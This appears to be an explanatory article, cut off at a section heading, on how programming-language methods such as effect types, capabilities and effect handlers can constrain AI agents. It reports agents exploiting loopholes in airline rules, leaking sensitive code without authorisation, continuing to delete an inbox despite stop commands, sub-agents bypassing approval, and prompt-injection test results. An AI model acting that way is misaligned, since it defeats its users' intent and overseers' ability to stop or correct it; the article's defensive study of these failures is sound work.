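# What programming language research can offer AI alignment beyond checking outputs

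## What do programming language researchers study, and why apply it to AI alignment?

Programming language research is the part of computer science that studies how to design the languages people use to write software, what each language makes easy or impossible to write, and what is true of every program written in it. AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it intend, including in cases they did not foresee. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to apply programming language research to alignment, because AI systems now do much of their work by writing and running programs, and language researchers know a good deal about limiting what a program can do.

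*RFC* (2026), a proposal for a new programming languages course at Brown University, describes the field as the "material science" of software. Programming language researchers develop the languages themselves, whereas formal methods researchers often take a language as given and prove things about systems, and software engineers treat it as one tool among many. On this account, a language can offer two kinds of guarantees. Some come with the language and hold for every program written in it. Others concern a single program, whose writer states a property and has a checker confirm it. Both kinds take effort, because the writer has to put the program into a form that the checker accepts, and people have often declined to make that effort. Part of the current interest comes from the hope that AI models will make it, since they readily rewrite code until it passes.

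### What a type checker does

A type is a class of values, such as numbers, text or dates. A type system is a set of rules by which a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, classifies each expression and rejects programs that combine them wrongly. Here are four lines in an invented language:

```
fare   : Number = 420
city   : Text   = "Lisbon"
total  : Number = fare + 35
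refund : Number = total - city
```

The checker goes through these lines without calculating anything. It records that `fare` is a number and `city` is text. Under its rules, adding two numbers gives a number, so the third line passes. Subtraction requires a number on each side, but `city` is text, so the checker rejects the program and none of the lines run. Without the check, the computer would run three lines and fail on the fourth. That hardly matters here, but it would if the third line had charged a credit card.

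Soundness is the theorem that every program the checker accepts has the property the type system is meant to guarantee. The proof in *Introducing Type Properties* (2021) has the usual two parts. "Progress" means that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step, so it never gets stuck on an operation such as subtracting a city from a number. "Preservation" means that an expression keeps its type after each step. Applying the two alternately extends the guarantee from single steps to whole runs. *Set-Theoretic Types for Erlang* (2026) uses such a proof to show that, under its type system for the language Erlang, a well-typed program either runs forever or ends in a value of its type.

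Soundness covers only the property that the types express. If the third line had read `fare - 35`, the checker would have accepted it and the total would have been wrong.

A sound checker that always gives an answer must also reject some harmless programs. This follows from Rice's theorem (1951), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if the faulty fourth line sat in a branch that runs only when 1 is greater than 2, it could never do damage, but most checkers would still reject the program.

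All of this is static checking, which happens before the program runs. Run-time checking tests a condition while the program executes. A static check covers every possible input and finds the fault before the program has done anything. A run-time check covers only the current run, but it can use the actual values. A budget limit usually needs a run-time check, because a fare isn't available until the airline's computer returns it. The drawback is that a run-time check can fail partway through a run, when the program may already have sent an email.

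Practical designs use both static and runtime checks. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets programs open files only through a special `Path` value. A program that supplies ordinary text instead fails the static check. Whether a `Path` stays inside the permitted folder can depend on links on the disk, so the system follows those links during the run and refuses any that lead outside.

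### How checking the parts can cover the whole

A large program can have millions of lines, so a type checker checks it one function at a time. A function is a named piece of code with a signature that states the types of its inputs and its result. The checker compares each function's body with its signature once. Wherever other code calls the function, the checker uses only the signature. If every body fits its signature and every call fits the signature of the function being called, the whole program is well-typed.

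This works even for some properties that seem to require checking the whole program. Tratt (2026), in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, gives the example of data races in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same data without coordination and at least one of them changes it. The error depends on the timing of two pieces of code that may be far apart. Rust gives each piece of data one owner, and when the data moves to a new thread, the old owner loses access. The compiler also works out which types of data can safely move to another thread, and the function that starts a thread accepts only those. The compiler can therefore check each function by itself, and data races become static errors.

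Tratt converted the software that builds his website to use threads in under five minutes, and it ran correctly the first time. This is one programmer's experience, but he otherwise doubts that the choice of language makes a profound difference. He also finds that AI often writes good code for a single function but struggles with tasks that require understanding the whole program. If that persists, languages that turn questions about the whole program into local ones would suit models well.

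But separate checking misses whatever the interface leaves out, so the interface has to include everything the rest of the program depends on. ACCU's *Local Reasoning Can Help Prove Correctness* includes in this the conditions that must hold before and after a call, and even tacit assumptions such as how long an object will exist.

### How an agent works

Suppose an AI assistant can read documents, book travel and send email. An employee asks it to read a conference invitation and the company's travel rules, book a trip to Lisbon, and email the itinerary to her manager.

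An agent consists of a language model, a harness and tools. The model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot book anything by itself. The harness is an ordinary program that sends the model the employee's request along with descriptions of the available tools, such as `readDocument`, `searchFlights`, `bookFlight` and `sendEmail`. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context (the text so far) and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness ends the run.

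*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) defines the loop mathematically. The context is a list [*x*, *o*₀, …, *o*ₖ], where *x* is the original request and each *o* is the output of one tool. The agent is a function from such a list to the next action, which is either to halt or to run a program *q* on an input *i*.

Many agents now write code instead of issuing tool calls one at a time. The travel assistant could write a short program that searches flights, discards those over budget and books the cheapest. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, note that writing code uses less text and makes tool use easier to audit. But more can go wrong, because a program in a general-purpose language can do far more than call four tools. Zhou and colleagues describe a choice between the control of a fixed list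 of tools and the expressiveness of free-form code. To get both, they propose running generated code only after it passes a type checker, and returning any type errors to the model so it can try again. *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026), based on a talk by the language designer Erik Meijer, presents a similar idea.

The argument is that if a language enforces a property for all well-typed programs, and everything the agent writes must be well-typed, then the property holds for the entire system. Zhou and colleagues add the important condition that the harness must be written in the same language.

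Franco and Gershenson, by contrast, show that no algorithm can predict for every agent whether it will do harm. For example, an agent might run a harmless program *p* and then, if *p* ever finishes, run a dangerous program *q*. Predicting whether this agent does harm requires predicting whether *p* finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but it remains intractable in general. They also show that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models.

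None of this refutes the language approach, but it does limit what the approach can do. The proofs rule out a checker that correctly sorts every agent into safe and dangerous. A type checker is less precise than that, and rejects some agents that would never have done harm. It would reject the agent above, for example, if running *q* needs a permission that the agent lacks, whether or not *p* finishes. Some properties still hold when parts are combined. "This function cannot send email" is one, because any function that calls an email-sending function must have a type that shows it. "Nobody gets hurt" may not hold for the whole even if it holds for each part. The method works for properties that someone has managed to define part by part, and how much of alignment has that form is an open question.

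### Three alignment problems

Specification is the problem of stating what people want. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from a simulated airline service desk, where the rules prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. To help distressed customers, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the customer to a cabin where changes were allowed and then changed the flight. Each step complied with the rules as written. When Anthropic reworded the rules to state that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the behaviour stopped. This is encouraging, but somebody had to notice the loophole before the rules could be reworded to close it.

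Oversight means that people, or systems acting for them, see what an AI does and can intervene. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, describes it as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A common form of monitoring is to ask a person before each risky action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated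 replacement, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects, but the results still show that asking a person for approval does not guarantee oversight.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, change and shutdown without resisting or manipulating. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, connected an agent to her email and told it to ask before acting. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox after working properly on a test inbox for weeks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, but adds that the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it and end the program there. By her account, the agent lost the original instruction during compaction,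 when the system shortens older context to make room. The case is weak evidence about the model's disposition, since losing an instruction is hardly resistance, but it shows how a correction can fail to take effect when it is only more text in the context.

### What a language can do besides verify output

The most familiar use of formal checking in AI is output verification, which checks a finished product, such as a piece of code or an answer, against a specification. This is very useful when a good specification exists. Odersky and colleagues point out that precise specifications of agent behaviour are often unavailable or impractical. This is one reason they prefer types, which require less specification.

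An agent can also produce a correct result by acting unacceptably. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks that separately test whether an agent finished the job and whether it did something the user had not authorised. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code there, then reports the correct fix. Someone who checked only the fix would find nothing wrong. Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers deliberately left those actions technically possible, so the figure measures what agents do when nothing blocks them.

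A programming language can limit which actions a program can express, so that the part of the travel assistant that reads invitations cannot send email. It can track where data goes, so that passport details reach the airline but never the manager's inbox. When a booking fails because the return date precedes the departure, a language can assign responsibility to either the code that supplied the dates or the booking tool that mishandled them. If the company's booking software is twenty years old and has no types, a language can still let it work alongside type-checked code, with run-time checks where the two meet. All of these methods assume that behaviour is a series of separate actions that a checker can inspect, which is debatable.

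The case for each method is, roughly, that it could help with a particular alignment problem, as follows. These claims need to be tested, and none of them follows from soundness alone.

| Language method | What it does | Alignment problem it is said to address |
|---|---|---|
| Effect systems | Show in a program's type which actions it can request | Oversight: people know before a run what cannot happen |
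| Effect handlers | Intercept a requested action and decide whether the program resumes | Oversight: a person can approve a booking before it goes through |
| Information-flow control | Labels data by secrecy or origin and restricts where it may go | Specification: one rule covers every route by which a secret could leave |
| Contracts and blame | Set out what each side owes the other and identify who broke the promise | Oversight: investigators can trace a failure to a component |
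| Refinement types | Attach a logical condition to a type, such as a fare below 900 euros | Specification: some intentions become checkable conditions |
| Gradual typing | Lets checked and unchecked code run together | Oversight: existing agents come under checks one part at a time |
| Capabilities | Tie each permission to a value that a program cannot forge and that can expire | Corrigibility: the harness can end an agent's access without its cooperation |

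## Can a type limit what an agent is able to do?

The types in the fare example describe only values. `total : Number` means that the result is a number, but the calculation could also have written a file or sent an email. An effect is anything a computation does besides returning a value, and an effect system is a type system that also tracks effects.

The idea dates from the 1980s. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) proposed languages in which every expression has both a type and an effect. Its purpose was optimisation rather than security. A compiler can arrange for two pieces of code to run at the same time only if neither changes something the other uses, so it needs information about their effects. Earlier methods worked out effects from a map of which procedures call which, but nobody can draw that map in advance when programs pass procedures around as data. In Lucassen's design,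 programmers declare effects at certain points, and the compiler infers the rest and checks that they are all consistent. A procedure's effect is part of its type, so it stays with the procedure when another part of the program stores it or passes it on.

This suits agents well, because a harness has to run code that doesn't exist until the model writes it. In an invented language, some of the travel assistant's functions might have these types:

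```
addFares  : (Number, Number) -> Number
readRules : Text -> Text       may read files
bookTrip  : Trip -> Receipt    may charge a card
planTrip  : Text -> Receipt    may read files, charge a card
```

A function's effects include those of every function it calls. Since `planTrip` calls `readRules` and `bookTrip`, the compiler rejects the program unless `planTrip`'s type lists the effects of both. `addFares` lists none, so neither it nor anything it calls can charge a card. The list is an upper limit on what a function does. For example, `planTrip` charges nothing if no flight fits the budget.

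The effects of some functions depend on their arguments. For example, a function that applies a given operation to every item in a list has whatever effects that operation has, and its type must express this. The language Koka, which Leijen (2013) describes, infers such effects automatically. Leijen also proves that if a program's type lacks the exception effect, the program never throws an unhandled exception.

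Despite this, effect systems remained rare outside research. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller could name only one in a widely used industrial language, Java's checked exceptions. They attributed this to the amount of extra text programmers had to write. Language models may now write that text for them.

### An agent that can only calculate

Zhou and colleagues built their system, ELBA, in Haskell, a language whose types show effects. ELBA's central function, `agent`, sends a model a prompt and a list of definitions it may use. The model replies with a program, which must have the type the surrounding code expects.

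The simplest example is a public calculator that expects an `Int`, a whole number. Suppose a user asks it to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial, and the model writes a program that does both. In Haskell, deleting files has the type `IO`, which covers all input and output. Any program that includes an `IO` step must also have an `IO` type. That doesn't match `Int`, so the checker rejects the program before any of it runs, even though the developer never wrote a rule about deletion.

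The result can still be the wrong number. The type also leaves out one effect, the query to the model. `agent` can return a plain `Int` even though it has sent the user's text to a model, perhaps on another company's computers.

### The bibliography agent

Most agents have to do more than calculate. Zhou and colleagues' main example searches for papers and writes a file of citations, under the rule that every entry in the file must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. In simplified form, the developer gives the agent three operations:

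```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first takes a search term and returns a list of DOIs, which are identifiers for papers. The second takes one DOI and returns the paper's database entry inside a wrapper called `Trusted`. The third adds an entry to the file and returns nothing, which Haskell writes as `()`.

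`BibIO` is an effect type that the developer defined for this purpose, and these three operations are the only ones that have it. The agent's program must have the type `BibIO ()`, so it can combine the three operations with any amount of effect-free code. Asked for the earliest paper on differential privacy, it could write:

```
do dois    <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   entries <- mapM dblpFetchBib dois
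   appendToBibFile (earliest entries)
```

The first line gets the identifiers and the second fetches the entry for each. In the third, `earliest`, a small function the agent wrote, compares the years and picks one entry. It only selects from entries that are already `Trusted`, so its result is also `Trusted` and `appendToBibFile` accepts it.

Suppose the model invents a paper. It can't save the entry with Haskell's ordinary function for writing files, because that function has type `IO` and doesn't fit in a `BibIO` program. It can't pass the invented text to `appendToBibFile`, which accepts only a `Trusted Bib`. It also can't wrap the text itself, because the developer has hidden the constructor, the function that creates `Trusted` values, inside the library. The only remaining source of `Trusted` entries is `dblpFetchBib`.

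Zhou and colleagues gave this agent 100 tasks and compared it with an ordinary agent that had a web search tool. Both used the model Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and the typed agent in none of 925. The ordinary agent also used about 65 times as much input text. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the types, since the ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory. A tool that fetches an entry and appends it in one step would presumably have made no errors either. With such a tool, however, Zhou and colleagues point out that the agent can no longer sort or filter entries with code, and the model has to read them one by one.

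The rule restricts only where entries come from. An agent could satisfy it by filling the file with real but irrelevant papers, or by writing nothing.

### Why sub-agents inherit the limit

An agent's program can call `agent` to create a sub-agent, but the sub-agent can never have more permissions than its parent. For example, the bibliography agent might look at one search result and then hand the job to a sub-agent with a better search term. That call sits inside a program of type `BibIO ()`, so Haskell infers that the sub-agent's program must have the same type. If the parent asked for an `IO ()` program instead, its own code would no longer type-check. The parent can give a sub-agent fewer permissions, for instance by giving it the type `Int`, which allows no effects.

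Zhou and colleagues prove that every type system property for a host language *L*, such as Haskell, is also one for *L*ₐ, which is *L* with agent calls added. Each agent call has an expected type and a limit *n* on how deeply agents may call further agents. A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls with visible effects in one run, and traces(*e*) is the set of traces that program *e* can produce. *P* is a type system property for type *t* if *P*(traces(*e*)) holds for every program *e* of type *t* in the language. For `BibIO ()`, *P* would be "everything written to disk came from DBLP".

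The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function in *L* that does the same job. This function queries the model, type-checks the reply, runs it if it passes, and otherwise returns a value that means "no result". The reply may contain more agent calls, so the proof uses induction on depth. At depth 0, the call and its replacement both return "no result". At depth *n* + 1, they receive the same reply, and any agent calls in it have depth at most *n*, where the replacement is already known to work. The resulting program is in *L* and has the same type and traces as the original. *P* holds for that program, so it holds for the original too.

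The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the type checker. Its main value is that it assumes very little about the model. It treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, so the result covers incompetent and hostile models alike. Real models can answer the same prompt differently each time, though Zhou and colleagues consider this irrelevant to the properties they study. But the theorem only carries over guarantees from the host language, so a developer who asks for an `IO ()` program gets almost no guarantee.

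### Capabilities and capture checking

An effect type like `BibIO` describes a kind of activity. The travel assistant may need something narrower, such as permission to write in one folder until the booking is complete. Defining a new effect type for every folder would be tedious.

Capabilities, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced in 1966, are a natural way to limit what an agent can do. A capability is an unforgeable value that gives any program holding it permission to use a resource. A program without the capability for a folder can't even try to write there. But a function can carry a capability inside it, so a harness might receive what looks like a harmless function from text to text, even though it holds a network connection.

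Capture checking, a feature of the language Scala 3, puts this information in the type. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a function that writes text to a file `f`:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)      has type      String ->{f} Unit
```

`String` is the input, and `Unit` means the function returns nothing of interest. The braces contain the capture set, which lists every capability the function might use. If the set is empty, the type is written `String -> Unit` and the function is pure, meaning it has no effects.

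Capture sets also let the compiler enforce a time limit. In this program, the agent gets access to a folder for the duration of a block:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/trips") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("lisbon.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The first line creates the capability `fs`, which is valid only until the closing brace. The second line builds a function that would read the file later, and the block returns that function. The last line calls it after the permission has ended. The compiler rejects this program because the function's type has to include `fs` in its capture set, and the type of a result that leaves the block can't include a capability that exists only inside it. Expiring permissions also let the harness cut off an agent, which matters for shutdown.

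None of this works if a program can discard the capture set or reach the outside world some other way. Ordinary Scala has features that allow both, such as unchecked conversions between types. Scala's *Safe Mode* forbids them and is meant for untrusted code, including code generated by agents. The official Scala documentation still describes capture checking as highly experimental and unstable.

### A container for secrets

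The travel assistant has to handle passport details, which it should not email to anyone. Restricting its tools won't achieve this if it needs both to read the passport file and to send email, because each action is permitted and the leak consists in combining them. Odersky and colleagues address this with a container called `Classified`. A simplified version, applied to the passport, looks like this:

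```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]

val passport = readClassified("passport.txt")
val ending   = passport.map(p => p.takeRight(3))
val leak     = passport.map(p => { mail.send(p); p })
```

The first two lines define the container. To work with its contents, a program passes a function to `map`, which applies it to the contents and puts the result in a new container. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions.

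The third line of code reads the passport file and gets a container, not the text itself. The fourth uses `map` with a function that takes the last three characters. That function uses no capabilities, so the compiler accepts it, and `ending` is another `Classified` value. In the last line, the function passed to `map` would email the passport number and then return it unchanged. Its input and output are both text, but it uses `mail`, so its type is `String ->{mail} String`. `map` requires `String -> String`, so the compiler rejects the program.

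The agent can still do useful work with such values. If it prints one, the model receives `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real contents on a separate channel. The harness can also let a second, trusted model summarise a classified document. The summary is returned in its own classified container, so the model that wrote the program sees neither the document nor the summary.

### What happened when agents used these types

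Odersky and colleagues implemented the design in TACIT, a system that compiles and runs Scala code for an agent. They tested it on a software project with a folder of secrets, using the models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. They ran each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, text that an agent is meant only to read but may obey as instructions. In 11 further tasks, the user asked for secrets, either directly or by social engineering. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as plain text.

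With the containers, no secret reached the output in any trial. Without them, Claude kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. These averages are high because most of the trials were injections, which both models nearly always resisted. But when the user asked for the secrets, Claude leaked them in 2 of 11 trials and MiniMax in 8 of 11.

The type system should produce a perfect score, so this result mostly shows that the implementation has no obvious holes. The agents also stayed useful, which was less predictable. With the containers, Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% without. Claude's improvement may be an artefact, since without the containers it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

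Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Only one attack in 1,926 trials counted as successful, and in that case the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that contained a planted recommendation. They describe TACIT's usefulness as comparable to that of CaMeL, a system that tracks data while the program runs, but the gap between the two varied by model and task. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With gemini-2.5-pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

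A further test concerned whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it slightly helped all three models:

| Model | Airline tasks solved: tool calls / typed code | Retail tasks solved: tool calls / typed code | Programs that needed a retry: airline / retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% / 45.2% | 53.3% / 57.0% | 1.58% / 0.32% |
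| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% / 61.0% | 75.1% / 77.5% | 1.43% / 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% / 58.6% | 74.6% / 75.5% | 7.93% / 1.57% |

When the compiler rejected a program, the agent usually fixed it in one or two attempts. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer descriptions of the tools' results and to the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with typed code and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

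A follow-up from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), suggests a larger loss in task performance. It lets the model write more of the agent's control flow, including calls to further agents. Each of those agents is permitted to use only the capabilities in scope where it is called. The compiler accepts or rejects each generated program as a whole, so if the first line changes an account balance and the second contains a type error, the balance stays the same. But on 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% this way and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper calls this "on par", which is hard to accept. A rejected program does nothing for the customer, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's programs for retail tasks and as many as 89% of a weaker model's programs for telecom tasks.

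The two studies used different models and asked for different amounts of code, so their results don't conflict outright. Using typed code seems to have little downside when the programs are short and the model writes Scala well. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Scala's scarcity in training data explains part of the problem. If so, better models should reduce it.

### What the types leave open

Odersky and colleagues name three things that TACIT does not attempt. It doesn't make the agent's answers correct. It doesn't close timing channels, so if a program's running time depends on a secret, someone who measures that time would learn something about the secret. And it doesn't control external commands. If the agent may start another program on the computer, the Scala compiler can't check what that program does, and the protection depends entirely on the list of permitted commands.

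Zhao and colleagues add that a type protects only as well as the permissions behind it. When they ran AgentDojo's attacks on LACUNA, 8 of 1,898 succeeded. They connect this to the compiler's general inability to stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. The travel assistant must be able to book flights, and no effect type distinguishes the flight to Lisbon that the employee wanted from one she didn't.

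### What a reviewer gains

The main benefit for oversight is that a person can decide what an agent may do without reading its code. Someone who sees `BibIO ()` knows that the program's only possible effects are searching DBLP, fetching entries and adding them to one file. This remains true even if the program is a thousand lines long or the model rewrites it every few seconds.

The short type depends on longer definitions. The reviewer has to know what `BibIO` permits, and somebody has to check that the library enforces it. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines, and the typed descriptions of the airline and retail tools have a few hundred each. That is a lot to read, but people need to read it only when it changes, and they can do so before an agent is waiting for an answer.

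Asking people to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than limiting the agent with types. Anthropic's testers mostly approved a plainly dangerous command when it came up among many harmless ones. Rules that match the text of commands are less tiring but easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in the programming agent Claude Code, in which its rules checked only the first of several joined commands.

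Microsoft's experience supports the same conclusion, though its engineers placed their controls in the running system rather than in types. After a year of operating Azure SRE Agent, which works on live cloud systems, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) concluded in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system by hand, and that an agent can bypass any control within its reach. They kept human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

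A type limits what an agent can do but doesn't predict what it will do. If the limit is narrow, as with the calculator, the task needs almost no other oversight. If an agent may write anywhere in a project folder, its type is just as short, but the reviewer learns much less from it. Types also help little when the right action depends on the circumstances at the time. An agent without the capability to delete email could not have emptied Summer Yue's inbox, but it could not have tidied it either. She wanted her agent to delete messages only after she had agreed, and a list of permitted effects cannot express that condition.

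## Can a language guarantee that a person is asked first?

Summer Yue's condition was that she agree before the deletion. Two language features can together express this condition. Effect handlers let a harness pause a program in the middle of an action and ask someone a question. Rules on the order of requests let a compiler check that the question comes before the action.

### How an effect handler works

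Normally, a program that books a flight calls the booking tool directly. With effect handlers, the program only requests the booking. In an invented language, `perform` marks a request:

```
arrangeTrip(flight) =
  receipt = perform BookFlight(flight)
  perform SendEmail(manager, receipt)
  "Trip booked"
```

The program pauses at the first `perform`, and control passes to a handler, a separate piece of code that determines what `BookFlight` does. The handler receives the flight and the continuation, a function that runs the rest of the paused program. Here, the continuation takes a receipt, emails it to the manager and returns "Trip booked". The handler can call the continuation with a real receipt, call it with a substitute, or abandon the program by never calling it.

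*Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013) develops this idea from exceptions, the errors that one part of a program raises and another catches. An exception has no continuation, because the program doesn't resume from the point where the exception was raised. The paper extends handling to operations that return something, such as reading a character, and shows that timeouts and rollbacks are also handlers.

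Human approval, a dry run and logging can each be a handler for `arrangeTrip`, where `k` is the continuation:

```
askFirst:  BookFlight(f), k  ->  if approved(f)
                                 then k(perform BookFlight(f))
                                 else "Not booked"
dryRun:    BookFlight(f), k  ->  k(sampleReceipt(f))
logging:   BookFlight(f), k  ->  record(f); k(perform BookFlight(f))
```

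In `askFirst`, `approved(f)` shows the flight to the employee and waits for an answer. If she agrees, the handler repeats the request, which goes to the next handler out and eventually to the real booking tool. If she declines, the handler drops `k`, so the manager gets no email either. `dryRun` continues with a made-up receipt, so it also needs a line for `SendEmail`. Without that line, the manager will receive an itinerary for a trip that nobody booked.

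`arrangeTrip` stays the same in all three cases. Handlers can also be nested, and their order matters. The log contains every booking the agent requested if `logging` is inside `askFirst`, but only the approved ones if it is outside. A handler can also let the employee edit a booking before approving it, by performing `BookFlight` with a different flight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists existing tools that give users this option.

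*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) shows the same flexibility in Python. One script runs unchanged with either live model calls or a handler that replays saved answers for testing. In another program, changing the handler let model calls run in parallel, which cut the time for each of three number puzzles from over 400 seconds to under 40.

### When a handler hides a request

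Agent frameworks already let developers add an approval step, but some calls can bypass it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as always requiring a person's approval, yet in some modes the system can approve the call before the developer's approval function runs.

Ordinary effect types have a different gap. They list only the requests that escape to the caller, so a request disappears from the type once a handler deals with it. In a dry run, the type no longer lists the booking. A rule about the type therefore can't require approval before a booking in the dry run, even though a dry run is meant to show what the real run would do.

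*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for agent systems that closes this gap by tracking requests in two ways. The effect row, written `![...]`, lists the requests that may escape. The request summary describes, in order, all the requests that a piece of code may make, including those that a handler intercepts.

Their main example is a program that reviews a code repository. A reviewer agent reads the code and proposes a patch, which is a set of changes. The program then asks a person for approval and applies the patch. In simplified notation:

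```
ReviewOnly    = only queryModel, read
ApprovedWrite = ask >> write

reviewer(diff)   ![read]         obeys ReviewOnly
applyPatch(p)    ![ask, write]   obeys ApprovedWrite
  if perform ask(p) then perform write(p)

preview = handler   write(p), k -> k()
```

The symbol `>>` means that at least one `ask` must come before any `write`. `applyPatch` has two possible complete traces. If the person declines, the trace is `ask`, and if she agrees, it is `ask, write`. With *g* for `ask` and *w* for `write`, the summary *A* and the set of permitted traces *P* are:

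*A* = *g* ; (1 ⊔ *w*)

*P* = 1 ⊔ *g* ; (*g* ⊔ *w*)\*

Here 1 is the empty trace, ⊔ means "or", the semicolon means "followed by", and the star means any number of repetitions. *P* therefore contains the empty trace and every trace that starts with an `ask`. The compiler must show that *P* contains every trace in *A* and every unfinished version of those traces. Together, these are the empty trace, *g* and *gw*, so `applyPatch` passes.

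In preview mode, the handler intercepts `write` and resumes the program without changing any file. The effect row shrinks to `![ask]`, but *w* stays in the summary and the compiler still checks the order.

Two small edits show what this adds. In the first, someone puts a `write` inside the reviewer and wraps it in the preview handler. The reviewer's row is still `![read]`, so an ordinary effect system doesn't detect the change, but the summary now contains a request that `ReviewOnly` forbids. No file changes, but one would if somebody later removed the handler. In the second edit, someone moves `write` above `ask` in `applyPatch`. The types and the row stay the same because a row has no order, but the summary records the order, so the compiler rejects the program.

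### When the compiler cannot decide

The compiler turns each rule into a small machine that reads requests one at a time. The machine for `ApprovedWrite` has three states, which can be called "not asked", "asked" and "violated". An `ask` moves it from "not asked" to "asked", where it stays. A `write` in the "not asked" state moves it permanently to "violated". The compiler works out which states the traces in a summary can reach:

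| Possible traces | States reached | What the compiler does |
|---|---|---|
| `ask`, or `ask, write` | Asked | Accepts the program |
| `write, ask` | Violated | Rejects the program |
| `ask, write`, or `write, ask` | Asked or violated | Accepts the program and keeps the machine as a monitor |

In the third case, the order depends on something the compiler can't determine, such as the contents of a file. The monitor then follows the program as it runs and stops it before a `write` that would break the rule. Tan and colleagues prove that every finite run obeys its rule, whether the compiler checked the rule in advance or left the check to a monitor.

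But the rule is weaker than it looks. It requires only one earlier `ask`, so the program could ask once and then write a hundred files. It also doesn't depend on the answer. Without the `if`, the program would write the patch even after a refusal and still satisfy the rule. Since handled requests count, a handler that answers every `ask` with "yes" also satisfies the rule without showing anyone a question.

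ETAS handles these cases with separate checks. The `if` checks the answer, and the host, the program that carries out the real actions, checks whether the person consented to this particular patch. The compiler guarantees only that the program makes a request first. The handlers and the host determine whether that request reaches a person and whether her answer covers the action. The theorems also assume that every outside action goes through the host.

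### Approval across delegation

The open-source agent goose can change and delete files freely in auto mode, while its other modes ask the user first, according to its documentation. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about a session in which the user had chosen to approve sensitive tools before they ran. When the agent delegated work to a second agent, the second one started in automatic mode and ran such tools without asking the user.

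In ETAS, an approval rule covers everything that happens inside the computation it applies to. When a parent agent calls a child agent, the child's summary becomes part of the parent's, so the check on the parent also covers an unapproved write by the child. During the run, each call adds its own monitors to those already active, and a request must satisfy all of them, so a child can add restrictions but never remove any. This protection covers only children that run as ETAS code. An agent that starts as a separate program with its own disk access would escape it.

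Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another way to handle delegation, which uses a classifier, a model that judges each action in place of a person. The classifier checks a task when an agent hands it to a sub-agent, then checks the sub-agent's actions when the sub-agent finishes. The first check is necessary because, to the sub-agent, the parent agent's instruction looks like a user's request. Unlike an order rule, a classifier can judge whether the task matches what the user wanted, but it sometimes judges wrongly.

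### What the tests of ETAS show

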